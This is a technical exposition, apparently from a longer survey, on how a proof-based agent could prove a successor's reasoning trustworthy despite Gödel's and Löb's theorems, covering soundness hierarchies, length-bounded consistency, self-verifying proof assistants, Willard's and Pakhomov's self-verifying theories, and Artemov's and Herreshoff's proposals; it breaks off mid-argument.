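1. IΣ₁ proves cut elimination, in a form that removes every lemma except those that come from induction axioms. So if IΣₙ proves a contradiction, it has a proof in which every formula is Σₙ.
2. IΣₙ₊₁ has a truth definition for Σₙ formulas, and proves that the definition treats "and", "not", "every" and the other logical words correctly.
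3. IΣₙ₊₁ then proves, by induction on the number of lines, that every line of such a proof is true. So 0 = 1 is not among them.

PA contains every IΣₙ. Any finite set of PA's axioms lies inside some IΣₙ, since a finite set of induction axioms has a most complex member. So PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms.

Consistency alone would let a parent trust only Π1 conclusions, such as "program e never opens the valve". A consistent extension of Q proves no false Π1 sentences, but a successor may also need to prove that a valve will eventually close, and a consistent theory can prove that even if it is false. For any formula φ, PA proves "if Q proves φ, then φ", using a truth definition complex enough to cover φ. A parent that reasons in PA can therefore prove the trust statement for a successor that searches for proofs in Q, or in IΣ₁₀₀, and approve the successor without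 seeing any of its proofs.

PA still cannot vouch for itself in this way. It proves the consistency of each finite part of PA separately, but not the general statement that every finite part is consistent. Any proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so the general statement is equivalent to Con(PA), which PA cannot prove.

Q cannot prove that each of its finite parts is consistent, because it has finitely many axioms and so is one of those parts, and it does not prove Con(Q). It does not even prove that pure logic, its smallest part, is consistent, at least with Bezboruah and Shepherdson's coding, because the list that counts as a proof of a contradiction in their model uses no arithmetical axioms.

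Having only finitely many axioms would be a problem for stronger theories too. The lecture notes *Second Incompleteness Theorem* state that PA proves "if φ, then φ is consistent" for every sentence φ in its language. Suppose a consistent theory in the same language contained PA and had only finitely many axioms, which we could join into one sentence φ. The theory would prove φ, hence the consistency of φ, hence its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. So no such theory exists, as Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved. PA therefore needs infinitely many axioms, and an agent that reasons in PA can always drop some of them to get a successor it can vouch for.

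### The hierarchy of soundness schemas

Setting axioms aside makes the successor weaker. A designer who wants the successor to reason in all of T has to make the parent stronger. The obvious way is to give the parent the soundness schema for T as axioms, including versions with a variable, such as the trust statement's "for every b". This gives a theory called T+1. A parent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that reasons in T. To approve a successor that reasons in T+1, a parent needs T+2, which adds the soundness schema for T+1. Löb's rule implies that each theory is strictly stronger than the one below it.

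The sequence continues through the ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω. Then come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω + ω, and after many more steps ω × ω. T+ω combines the axioms of all the theories T+n. A proof in T+ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some T+n. T+(ω+1) then adds the soundness schema for T+ω. The construction works for every computable ordinal, meaning one for which some program can arrange the smaller ordinals in order. A program can list the theorems of each of these theories, so Löb's rule applies to all of them.

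Every chain of agents that descends this hierarchy is finite. In such a chain, the first agent reasons in T+α₀, the second in T+α₁, and so on, and each agent approves the next by proving its successor's theory sound.

An agent in T+α can prove T+β sound only if β is less than α. If β were α or more, T+β would include everything in T+α, so the agent would also be proving its own theory sound, and by Löb's rule that theory would be inconsistent. The ordinals therefore decrease down the chain, with α₀ > α₁ > α₂ and so on. Every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, so some agent k has the smallest ordinal in the chain. Agent k can't approve a successor, because the successor's ordinal would have to be smaller still, and the chain ends there.

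Starting at an infinite ordinal lets the designer postpone choosing the length of the chain. An agent in T+ω can approve a successor in T+1,000,000 or in T+10¹⁰⁰, but it has to pick some finite level, which then limits the number of later approvals. A chain that starts at T+(ω+ω) involves two such choices. Every chain in this hierarchy is finite, whatever its starting level. The proof covers only this hierarchy, so it does not rule out an endless chain of theories built in another way.

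Alan Turing studied a similar hierarchy in 1939, adding consistency statements where T+1 adds soundness. He found that every true Π1 sentence is provable at some level. In 1962, Solomon Feferman proved that if we start from PA and add soundness schemas with variables, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some level. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) revisits this result.

Turing's proof shows why this does not escape incompleteness. A theory refers to an ordinal through a notation, which is a program that generates the levels below it. Given a true Π1 sentence φ, Turing wrote a notation that goes through the finite levels one at a time while checking φ for counterexamples. If it found one, it would jump to the theory it was helping to define. Since φ is true, it never jumps, and it names ω + 1. The theory at this level assumes that the levels below are consistent. It also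 proves that if φ had a counterexample, those levels would include the theory itself, which would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. This contradicts the assumption, so the theory proves φ.

The proof of φ is correct, but to know that the notation names an ordinal, we must already know φ. Turing wrote that the theorem was "of no value" in this respect, according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021). A parent agent has the same problem. If it accepts a notation without good reason to think it names an ordinal, the proof that chains end and the reason for trusting the theory no longer apply. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) avoids the difficulty by going only as far as the ordinal ε₀, below which there is a standard notation.

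### What the successors lose

A successor lower in the hierarchy cannot prove everything its parent could. The unprovable statements always include the consistency of the successor's own theory, but some look more ordinary. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in terms of powers of 2, with the exponents written that way too. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has over 121 million digits.

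Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. If we replace the changing base with ω, each number in the sequence becomes an ordinal, and the ordinals decrease at every step, so the sequence ends for the same reason that a chain of agents does. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove this theorem. PA proves it for each starting number, and also proves that it can do this for every starting number. With the soundness schema for PA, the general theorem follows. So a parent in PA+1 can prove that a program that computes any Goodstein sequence until it reaches 0 will always halt, but its successor in PA cannot.

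The losses continue below PA. In the table, each parent can prove the consistency of the successor's theory.

| Parent's theory | Successor's theory | A theorem the successor loses |
|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | PA | Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 |
| IΣ₂ | IΣ₁ | The Ackermann function, which outgrows every function definable by simple nested loops, always has a value |
| IΣ₁ | IΔ₀ + superexp | Repeating superexponentiation k times always gives a value, for every k |
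| IΔ₀ + superexp | Q | 2ˣ always exists, and x + y = y + x |

Most of these theorems concern functions that no computer could evaluate except on tiny inputs. Harvey Friedman has conjectured that elementary arithmetic is enough to prove every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement involves only finite objects. If he is right, successors could use much weaker theories before losing any mathematics that a builder would miss. The more serious loss is that each successor is less able than its parent to approve further successors by this method.

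### Trust with a time limit

The parent needs less than this if its successor has a known deadline. A successor that runs for at most a trillion steps cannot read a proof longer than a trillion symbols, so the parent can ignore longer ones. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A consistent T proves each of these statements by checking every candidate proof, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with n.

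Friedman asked in 1979 whether much shorter proofs of Con(T, n) exist. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) recounts that Friedman had shown that any proof of Con(T, n) in T has length at least n^ε, for some fixed ε greater than 0. In the 1980s, Pudlák proved that for a wide class of theories, T has proofs of Con(T, n) whose length in symbols is at most polynomial in n, although the analogy with Gödel's theorem might suggest that the shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial.

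The short proofs work because a proof of n symbols contains no formula longer than n symbols. Formulas up to that length have a truth definition whose length grows only polynomially with n. T can use this definition to show that each line of any such proof is true, from first to last. This is the line-by-line argument again, but it uses a different truth definition for each n, so it never proves the general statement Con(T).

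The same argument shows that the last line of the proof is true. So for any φ, T proves "if T has a proof of φ of at most n symbols, then φ", and the length of this proof is polynomial in n. This is the trust statement that a parent was missing, for the case where its successor has a deadline. Both agents can then reason in T, so the parent does not need to be stronger than its successor. The deadline limits only the length of the successor's proofs, but their conclusions may still concern every future step of some program.

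The parent's proof is also easy to produce. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) shows that a program can write out the proof of Con(T, n) in polynomial time, and that S¹₂ proves that the program always succeeds. So if T contains S¹₂, it proves that, for every n, T proves Con(T, n). To derive Con(T) from this, T would need the soundness schema, which it lacks.

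The parent's proof has to grow with the successor's lifetime. Pudlák improved Friedman's lower bound to about n/(log n)² for one standard way of writing proofs. When n is a trillion symbols, this is roughly 600 million symbols, ignoring the constant factor. Writing that many is feasible, but the parent's proof still can't be much shorter than the longest one the successor could ever read. The parent therefore cannot use a short proof to vouch for a successor that will read vastly longer proofs than the parent can write.

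The length of the vouching proof also limits how long a chain of agents can be. Suppose that vouching for proofs of n symbols takes a proof of n² symbols. An agent that can handle 10¹⁶ symbols can vouch for a successor that handles 10⁸, which can vouch for one that handles 10⁴, and after two more approvals the limit is 10 symbols. If vouching took only 10n symbols, each approval would divide the limit by 10, and the chain could be about four times as long. A handful of successors might be enough for an agent with a fixed project to finish, but not for one that has to maintain itself indefinitely.

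A parent with theory T can prove that the stronger theory T + Con(T) has no contradiction within n symbols by checking every case, but Pudlák conjectures that such proofs cannot have length polynomial in n. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA does have polynomial-length proofs of this kind for PA plus a "slow" consistency statement, which PA does not prove but which is much weaker than Con(PA). So a parent could vouch, up to a deadline, for a successor whose theory is slightly stronger than its own.

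The conjecture would be very hard to prove. Pudlák points out that if a sufficiently weaker theory had no polynomial proofs of Con(T, n), this would imply P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Even if polynomial proofs exist, T + Con(T) cannot prove that any particular method for producing them in T always works. T + Con(T) proves that T's Π1 theorems are true, so if it could also prove that the method works, it could prove its own consistency.

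*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers someone who doubts that PA is consistent and accepts only a much weaker system. If conjectures like Pudlák's are right, any proof she could read in that system would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so it would give her little reason to stop looking for longer ones. A cautious parent with a weak theory would be in the same position when judging a successor that reasons in PA.

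### Provers that verify provers

Proof assistants are the closest existing software to agents that act only on proofs, and several research groups have used one proof assistant to verify another, or to verify a model of itself. A proof assistant relies on a kernel, a small program that checks every step. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which used the proof assistant Lean for a large collaborative study of algebraic laws, warns that a bug in the kernel might let someone obtain a certified proof of a false statement. This is one reason to run a second, independently written checker.

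To trust a kernel completely, we need to know that it accepts only correct proofs in its theory T, and that T proves only true statements. The parent in the valve example could use T to prove the counterpart of the first condition for its successor's program, but could not prove that T is sound. Similarly, verifying a proof assistant's code takes a lot of work but may need no extra axioms, while proving its theory sound always needs some.

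John Harrison's *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006) addressed the soundness of a whole theory. HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which covers sets and functions as well as numbers. Harrison wrote a detailed model of its kernel of about 400 lines of code inside HOL Light itself, leaving out the rules for making new definitions. HOL Light proves that the modeled logic, minus the axiom that an infinite collection exists, is consistent. With an extra axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets, HOL Light proves that the modeled logic is consistent with that axiom of infinity included.

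Both proofs build a collection of sets in which all the axioms are true. Without the axiom of infinity, finite sets are enough, and ordinary HOL Light can form the collection of all of them. With the axiom, the collection has to be larger than anything HOL Light can prove to exist. Harrison's two results match a designer's two options, which are to weaken the successor or strengthen the parent.

Milawa, which Jared Davis described in his 2009 doctoral thesis, can replace its own proof-checking code. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only very detailed proofs. The user then writes a more powerful checker that accepts larger steps, and uses the current checker to prove that every formula the new one accepts has a proof under the original rules. Milawa then switches to the new checker, and the user can repeat the process. Löb's rule does not prevent this, because each proof shows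 only that accepted formulas are provable, not that they are true. Milawa's switching rule lets it treat the new checker's acceptance of a formula as a proof of that formula, much as Weaver's machine could treat a proof of □A like a proof of A.

However powerful the later checkers become, they never prove anything that the first one could not. If Milawa's original logic were unsound, every later checker would be unsound too. In 2014, Magnus Myreen and Davis used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its implementation, down to the machine code, produces only true theorems. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, and the result also depends on the accuracy of their model of the processor.

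*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, describes a tool for HOL4 that takes a statement φ and produces the matching instance of the soundness schema, "if φ is provable in higher-order logic, then φ". The tool also assumes that a large cardinal exists, an infinity so big that the sets below it form a self-contained universe. By soundness, a provable φ is true inside that universe, and the tool then has to show that φ means the same outside it. The paper also extends the method to a version of parametric polymorphism, a proposed way for agents to approve successors indefinitely, by assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals.

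Rocq, known until recently as Coq, has the most complete verified checker for a theory close to its own. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes a specification of Coq's type theory, proofs of its main properties, and a type checker proved correct and complete, meaning that it accepts exactly the well-typed programs. In Coq, a proof is a kind of program and a theorem is its type, so checking types is checking proofs. The project, now called MetaRocq, also proves that its checker always finishes, but it takes as an axiom that every well-typed program simplifies to a final form in finitely many steps, a property called normalization, according to *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025).

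Gödel's theorem makes this axiom hard to remove. A proof of a contradiction would be a program of a type that has no members. By normalization, it would simplify to a final form of the same type, and one can check directly that no such form exists. Normalization therefore implies consistency, so Rocq cannot prove normalization for its own full theory unless Rocq is inconsistent. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) proves normalization instead of assuming it, but for a smaller type theory with fewer universes (collections of types) than the Coq in which it works. Coq's additional universes give it the strength needed for the proof.

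Lean is at an earlier stage. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the original C++ kernel. He wrote it in Lean, and it can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, though it runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. He had also begun to formalize Lean's type theory and relate the checker to it. As of 2025, *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* listed Lean4Lean among the projects without a proof connecting the checker to the formalized theory.

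| Work | What it proved | Where | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison, first result | The logic of HOL Light without infinity is consistent | HOL Light | None |
| Harrison, second result | The full logic of HOL Light, without its rules for definitions, is consistent | HOL Light | A larger universe of sets |
| Milawa | New checkers accept only what the first one could prove | Milawa | None, but the first checker must be sound |
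| Myreen and Davis | Milawa is sound down to its machine code | HOL4 | An accurate model of the processor |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | "If φ is provable, then φ", for a given φ | HOL4 | A large cardinal |
| MetaRocq | A checker for most of Rocq's theory is correct, complete and always finishes | Rocq | Normalization |
| Lean4Lean | Initial results about Lean's theory and checker | Lean | No full correctness theorem as of 2025 |

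Lean's logic is slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, according to *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), so even the usual foundation for mathematics is too weak to prove it consistent. Carneiro hopes to use Lean4Lean to justify future changes to Lean's kernel, which would be a real case of a system approving its successor. If a new kernel only checks the same rules faster, Lean could in principle prove that it accepts nothing the old rules forbid. If the new kernel adds stronger axioms, Lean cannot prove the new theory consistent, and its developers would have to justify the axioms another way.

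## Which theories prove their own consistency, and could an agent use one?

Some consistent theories prove their own consistency. The computer scientist Dan Willard described a family of them in *Self-verifying axiom systems* (1993). They prove translated versions of all PA's Π1 theorems, and some Π1 sentences that PA does not prove. But they do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product, and some do not even prove that every number has a successor. A parent agent that reasoned in such a theory could prove only a weakened trust statement, which gets weaker with each generation of successors.

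### A consistency axiom that refers to itself

Adding the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from T together with this axiom" to a theory T easily gives a theory that proves its own consistency. Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how to encode such a self-referential sentence. The enlarged theory proves its own consistency in one line, by citing the axiom, but it is usually inconsistent. If T is PA, for example, the enlarged theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, because it contains PA and proves its own consistency.

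Willard looked for theories weak enough to stay consistent when they include such an axiom. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, starts from a strong theory A, such as PA, and builds a theory called IS(A) with four groups of axioms:

- definitions of a name for each number
- rules for calculating with a few basic operations, and an axiom that any two numbers have a sum
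- for each Π1 sentence φ, the axiom "if A proves φ, then φ"
- the axiom that no proof of 0 = 1 of a certain kind exists from all these axioms, including this one

The third group gives IS(PA) all of PA's Π1 theorems. It also includes "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to Con(PA). So a parent that reasons in IS(PA) can trust a successor's PA-proofs of Π1 sentences, but only because IS(PA) assumes that such proofs are trustworthy.

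Willard proved that IS(A) is consistent if A is consistent and the axioms in the third group are true. This theorem and our confidence in PA are the reason to believe that IS(PA) is consistent, and its one-line proof of its own consistency gives us no further reason.

### Arithmetic without growth

Willard replaces addition and multiplication with basic operations that include subtraction, division, roots and logarithms, all rounded to whole numbers. None gives a result larger than its largest input. They can still express sums and products. For positive x and y, "x + y = z" becomes "z − x = y", and "x · y = z" becomes "z ÷ x = y and (z − 1) ÷ x < y". For example, 3 · 4 = 12 because 12 ÷ 3 is 4, while 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3.

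In this language, IS(PA) proves that if z is the product of x and y, then z is also the product of y and x, but it does not prove that every x and y have a product.

This matters because a Gödel-style contradiction needs a short proof about a number large enough to encode that proof. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, explains the difference by comparing doubling with squaring. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 1,025. A proof with n lines of squaring defines a number with about 2ⁿ digits, more than enough to encode those lines, but n lines of doubling give only about n digits, which is too few. This is an intuition rather than a proof, and Willard published the full argument in 2005.

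### Which proofs each version covers

The consistency axiom of IS(A) covers only semantic tableau proofs. To prove ψ this way, we assume ψ is false and break sentences into simpler ones, branching whenever there are two possibilities, until every branch contains a sentence and its negation. A tableau proof can't establish a lemma and then use it, because it lacks the rule that derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Ordinary proofs, which Willard calls Hilbert-style, have this rule.

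Tableau proofs gain the same power if we make a seemingly harmless change and allow "φ or not φ" to be added at any point, for any φ. To prove ψ, we can then split the proof into a branch with φ, which we close using a proof of φ → ψ, and a branch with not-φ, which we close using a proof of φ. This uses φ as a lemma, and the result is about as long as the two proofs combined.

Every sentence "φ or not φ" already had a tableau proof, so the change adds no theorems and only shortens some proofs. But Willard shows that if A proves the usual laws of arithmetic, the theory becomes inconsistent when its consistency axiom covers these shorter proofs. The theory stays consistent if φ may contain only bounded searches, but not if φ can be any sentence of the form "for every x, there is a y such that ...". Willard conjectured that it also stays consistent when φ can be any Π1 sentence, but had not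 proved this by 2020.

The main versions combine different operations with different kinds of proof.

| Theory | Growing operations it proves always have a value | Proofs covered | What it proves about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS(A) | Addition | Tableau | None ends in 0 = 1 |
| ISλ(A) | Addition | Tableau | Their conclusions hold for numbers below some root of another number |
| IS_Tab-1(A) | Addition and doubling | Tableau, with Π1 and Σ1 lemmas | No two prove a Π1 sentence and its negation |
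| ISREF(A) | None | Hilbert | Their conclusions hold for every number with at least two numbers above it |
| ISTR(A) | Bitwise "or" | Hilbert | Their conclusions hold for numbers below half of another number |
| ISCE(A) | None | Hilbert | They are consistent |
| IQFS(A) | None of successor, addition and multiplication | Hilbert | They are consistent, if a conjecture is true |

Bitwise "or" combines the binary digits of two numbers, so it can make 7 from 4 and 3 but cannot make 8 from numbers no larger than 7. ISCE(A) therefore needs infinitely many constants, one for each power of two. In *On How the Introducing of a New θ Function Symbol*, Willard (2016) presents IQFS(A), which replaces them with the constants 0, 1 and 2 and a new operation, θ, that can build every other number. He calls the unproved conjecture almost certainly true.

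Willard's 2009 theory is an exception to this pattern. According to *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, it proves that products always exist and that no Herbrand proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. This is possible because a Herbrand proof can use axioms, but not theorems, as intermediate steps, and the existence of products is a theorem, not an axiom. The theory does not prove its own consistency for tableau proofs, which can be exponentially shorter than Herbrand proofs.

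These combinations can't be improved much. Willard (2002), in *How to extend the semantic tableaux and cut-free versions*, found a true Π1 sentence V such that no consistent, finite extension of Q + V proves its own tableau consistency. The limit is stricter for Hilbert proofs. Robert Solovay told Willard in 1994 that he had extended Pudlák's theorem to theories that prove only the basic laws of arithmetic and that every number has a successor. Solovay never published the result, but Willard's 2001 paper includes a version of the proof.

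### Why these theories do not contradict Pudlák's theorem

By Pudlák's theorem, no consistent, computably enumerable theory interprets Q together with a statement of its own consistency for ordinary proofs. The theorem does not apply to ISREF(A) because ISREF(A) does not interpret Q. The proof that ISREF(A) is consistent shows why it does not.

Instead of one consistency axiom, ISREF(A) has an axiom for each sentence ψ. If a Hilbert proof of ψ mentions only constants up to i, and there is a number above i, then ψ holds in the finite world of the numbers 0 to i. In other words, ψ is true if "every number" and "some number" refer only to those numbers. Willard shows that all these axioms are true:

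1. Suppose one is false. Then there is a proof whose constants go up to i but whose conclusion fails in the world of 0 to i. Choose such a proof with the smallest possible i.
2. Since the conclusion fails in that world, so does some axiom in the proof.
3. It can't be an ordinary axiom. The ordinary axioms are true general statements about operations that never exceed their inputs, so they stay true when we discard the numbers above i.
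4. It must therefore be one of the new axioms. For it to fail in the world of 0 to i, that world must contain a counterexample with some smaller number j in place of i. This contradicts the choice of i.

It follows that any finite set of ISREF(A)'s axioms has a finite model. An interpretation of Q would need only finitely many of these axioms, because Q has only seven axioms to translate. The interpretation would therefore give a finite model of Q, which is impossible because Q's first two axioms require infinitely many numbers.

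IS(A) avoids the theorem for a different reason. It proves that every number has a successor, and Vítězslav Švejdar showed that Q can be interpreted in a weaker variant of Q where sums and products need not exist. IS(PA) contains that variant, so it interprets Q. But it proves consistency only for tableau proofs, and Pudlák's theorem concerns ordinary ones. Turning an ordinary proof into a tableau can increase its size by a tower of exponentials, and IS(PA) cannot prove that such large numbers exist.

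### A set theory with no consistency axiom

Willard's theories prove their own consistency using axioms he wrote for that purpose. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) gives a more natural example, a set theory that represents numbers as finite sets in the usual way. It proves that each particular hereditarily finite set (one that can be built from the empty set in finitely many steps) exists. It also proves a natural statement of its own consistency for Hilbert proofs.

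Like ISREF(A), this theory has infinitely many axioms, and every finite set of them has a finite model. It therefore does not interpret Q.

Roughly, Pakhomov's theory proves its own consistency because any proof uses only finitely many axioms, which are all true in some finite collection of sets. We can check in that collection that every line of the proof is true, so the proof doesn't end in a contradiction. But the collection can be enormous, because we build it in stages and each stage raises 2 to the previous number of sets. The first five stages give 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 sets, and the sixth gives 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Elementary arithmetic can carry out this check only for proofs whose codes are small enough for such a stack of exponentials to have a value. Pakhomov proves that this is enough, because his theory proves a Π1 sentence exactly when elementary arithmetic proves that the sentence holds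 for numbers this small.

The theory cannot prove that every number has a larger one. A proof would use only finitely many axioms, and those axioms have a finite model, but a model in which every number has a larger one must be infinite.

### What a parent agent could prove

A parent that reasoned in IS(PA) could still prove that a program never opens the valve whenever PA can prove it. But it would have trouble proving that a program gives an answer on every input. It could not prove this of a program that squares numbers, and a parent that reasoned in ISREF(PA) or Pakhomov's theory could not even prove it of a program that adds one.

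An agent using one of these theories would also have trouble with records of program runs. In Heck's hexadecimal code, adding one symbol to a record multiplies its code by 16, which is four doublings, so IS(PA) proves that the longer record exists. Joining two records takes a product roughly as large as one code times the other, and IS(PA) does not prove that this product exists. So a parent using IS(PA) can't combine a run of one program with a run of another, even when it has general facts about both. ISREF(PA) does not prove even that every record can be extended by one symbol.

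A proof of consistency doesn't give the parent the trust statement either. Let T be any consistent theory that can verify its own particular proofs by calculation, as Willard's theories can. Let G be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". Suppose T proves the trust statement for G, "if T proves G, then G". Then T proves that if it proves G, it doesn't prove G. So T proves that it doesn't prove G, and therefore proves G. But T can verify that proof by calculation, so it also proves "T proves G", which makes it inconsistent. T therefore doesn't prove the trust statement for G. G is a Π1 sentence, the same type of sentence as one stating that a program never does harm.

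In stronger theories, consistency implies that every provable Π1 sentence is true. This fails in Willard's theories because the usual argument turns a counterexample into a proof of the sentence's negation, and these theories do not prove that a number large enough to code that proof always exists.

Willard found a weaker substitute, the tangibility reflection principle. In ISREF(A), it states that if ψ is provable, then ψ is true when "every number" covers only numbers up to x, for any tangible x, meaning any x with at least two numbers above it. A Σ1 sentence, such as "this program halts", contains nothing to restrict, so ISREF(A) proves the full trust statement for it. In PA, Löb's rule would make such a proof useless. In the valve example, a parent could prove for any particular code b that the valve closes if the successor enters b and the record of this has a tangible code.

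The parent loses very little with one successor, but the loss grows if that successor approves a third agent using the same principle. The successor's guarantee about the third agent leaves out numbers without two others above them, so the parent's guarantee about that agent leaves out numbers without four others above them. In ISTR(A), each generation halves the range instead, and in ISλ(A), each generation takes a root of it. If the range ended at 10⁶⁴ and the root were a square root, four generations would reduce it to 10⁴.

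Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a design that could approve successors indefinitely. They did not adopt Willard's systems, because with them each generation of agents would reason about smaller numbers than the one before.

Their objection matters less for an agent that needs guarantees only up to a fixed limit, because ISREF(A) has a name for each particular number and so can prove that 10¹⁰⁰ is tangible. But such an agent doesn't have to give up the successor function, since it can reason in PA, which proves the trust statement for all proofs up to any given length.

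### Willard on confidence in one's own reasoning

Willard also thought his theories might help explain human confidence. In 2001 he asked how people find the energy and desire to think and prove theorems if no conventional theory can assume its own consistency. His partial answer was that a "Thinking Being" can assume that whatever he proves is true for tangible numbers. Willard later described this as an instinctive faith in one's own consistency, and acknowledged that it falls short of a full proof.

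In 2020 Willard extended the idea to machines. He suggested that AI systems would be more effective if they were consistent and as aware of their own consistency as the theorems allow. He gave no experiment or design to support this.

People don't need a proof of consistency before they can think with confidence, though the question about them assumes they do. A mathematician can use PA and believe that it is consistent without proving this in PA. Likewise, a proof-based agent can act on its own proofs without the trust statement, which it needs only to approve another agent's reasoning.

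### Changing what "provable" means

Another approach is to keep PA and change the formula for provability. Rosser's version counts a proof of φ only if no smaller number codes a proof of φ's negation. PA can then prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense. Some number n codes a proof of 0 ≠ 1, and PA can check that no number below n codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 coded by a larger number would not count, because n is smaller.

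The drawback is that this argument barely depends on whether T is consistent. Even if T were inconsistent, Rosser's consistency sentence would still be true as long as T's first proof of 0 ≠ 1 came before its first proof of 0 = 1.

In 1960 Solomon Feferman changed the definition of an axiom instead. In his version, an axiom of PA counts only if it is consistent with all of PA's axioms that have smaller codes. PA proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms that count, because any proof uses finitely many of them, and the one with the largest code is by definition consistent with the others.

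PA is consistent, so Feferman's definition counts every axiom of PA and gives the same theorems. PA can even prove that each particular axiom counts, because it proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. But if PA were inconsistent, Feferman's definition would leave out the axioms that caused the inconsistency, and his consistency sentence would still be true. Following Feferman, Willard calls such definitions "numerical" but not "intensional", meaning that they pick out the right sentences without preserving the meaning of "provable".

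Neither definition helps a parent much. If its successor acts on ordinary PA proofs, the parent needs to show that every statement with an ordinary proof also has a proof in Feferman's sense. PA can't prove this in general, because the case of 0 = 1 would imply Con(PA). The successor can't follow Feferman's definition directly either, because no finite calculation establishes that a set of axioms is consistent.

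A successor can follow Rosser's rule. After finding a proof, it would search all smaller numbers for a proof of the negation, which would take time exponential in the length of the proof it found. The parent could then prove that the successor never accepts 0 = 1. But it could not prove both distributivity and internal necessitation for this kind of acceptance, because the twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem would then apply. The argument about G also works for Rosser's and Feferman's definitions, so there is always some sentence for which the parent can't prove the trust statement.

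### A separate proof for every case

Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency with its usual axioms and the usual definition of a proof. In *The provability of consistency* (2019), he replaces the single sentence Con(PA) with a series that contains, for each finite sequence of formulas D, the statement "D is not a proof of 0 = 1 in PA".

Each statement is easy to prove, since PA can check D. Artemov gives a more informative method, which he later called a selector proof. A program reads D and finds its most complex formula. It then writes the usual line-by-line argument for D as a PA proof, using a truth definition for formulas up to that complexity. PA also proves that the program succeeds for every D.

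This does not prove Con(PA), because the program uses a different truth definition for each level of complexity, and no single definition covers every level. As in Weaver's example, PA proves that every case is provable, but cannot derive the general statement from this without the soundness schema.

Artemov replies that the series expresses the original meaning of consistency, which is that no actual sequence of formulas proves a contradiction. He considers Con(PA) a stronger claim because, in some models of PA, "every number" includes infinitely large objects that do not code any real proof. He also sees no reason to demand a single sentence for consistency, since PA's induction principle is itself a series of axioms.

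The usual objection to Artemov's approach is that a consistency proof should rule out all contradictions in one theorem. Willard calls the approach "certainly very useful" but not a panacea, because it replaces the single consistency theorem that David Hilbert wanted with infinitely many theorems. He adds that Artemov claims to have achieved Hilbert's goals only "somewhat".

The disagreement is sharper for the theory PA + "PA is inconsistent". Artemov's method works for this theory too, so for each particular D, the theory proves that D is not a proof of a contradiction. But it also proves that some proof of a contradiction exists. Artemov can point out that the theory is consistent, so what it proves about each D is true, and its claim that a proof of a contradiction exists is false. A critic can answer that a theory that proves its own inconsistency should not count as having proved its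 own consistency.

A parent agent needs the general statement, whichever of the two should be called "consistency". If it applied Artemov's program to each proof as it arrived, it would be back to checking proofs one at a time.

The parent could instead adopt a rule that lets it conclude a statement holds in every case once its theory proves that every case is provable in that theory. But if the theory contains PA and a program can list its theorems, this rule makes it inconsistent. The theory already proves that every case of its own consistency is provable, so the rule would let it prove its consistency outright. The rule is safe when applied only to proofs in a weaker, sound theory, but then the successor must again be weaker than its parent.

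## Can an agent keep ordinary arithmetic and still approve its successors?

An agent can keep all of PA and approve successors without end, at least if its goal is that something never happens. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains two constructions. Marcello Herreshoff's uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. However, these theories also prove a falsehood, and a sound version allows less trust. Benja Fallenstein's uses a single theory with an extra constant of unknown value. Two later proposals, one by Weaver in 2013 and one in a 2024 paper on logics of belief, do not solve the problem for a successor that acts.

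### A sequence that collapses

Chains of agents in the hierarchy of soundness schemas end because ordinals cannot decrease forever. Herreshoff's sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … has no bottom level. In its simplest form, Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every formula φ.

Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition. A proof is needed because the definition looks circular, since each theory refers to the next and there is no last one. But every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. Let S be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent".

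1. Suppose PA proves S. Every Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
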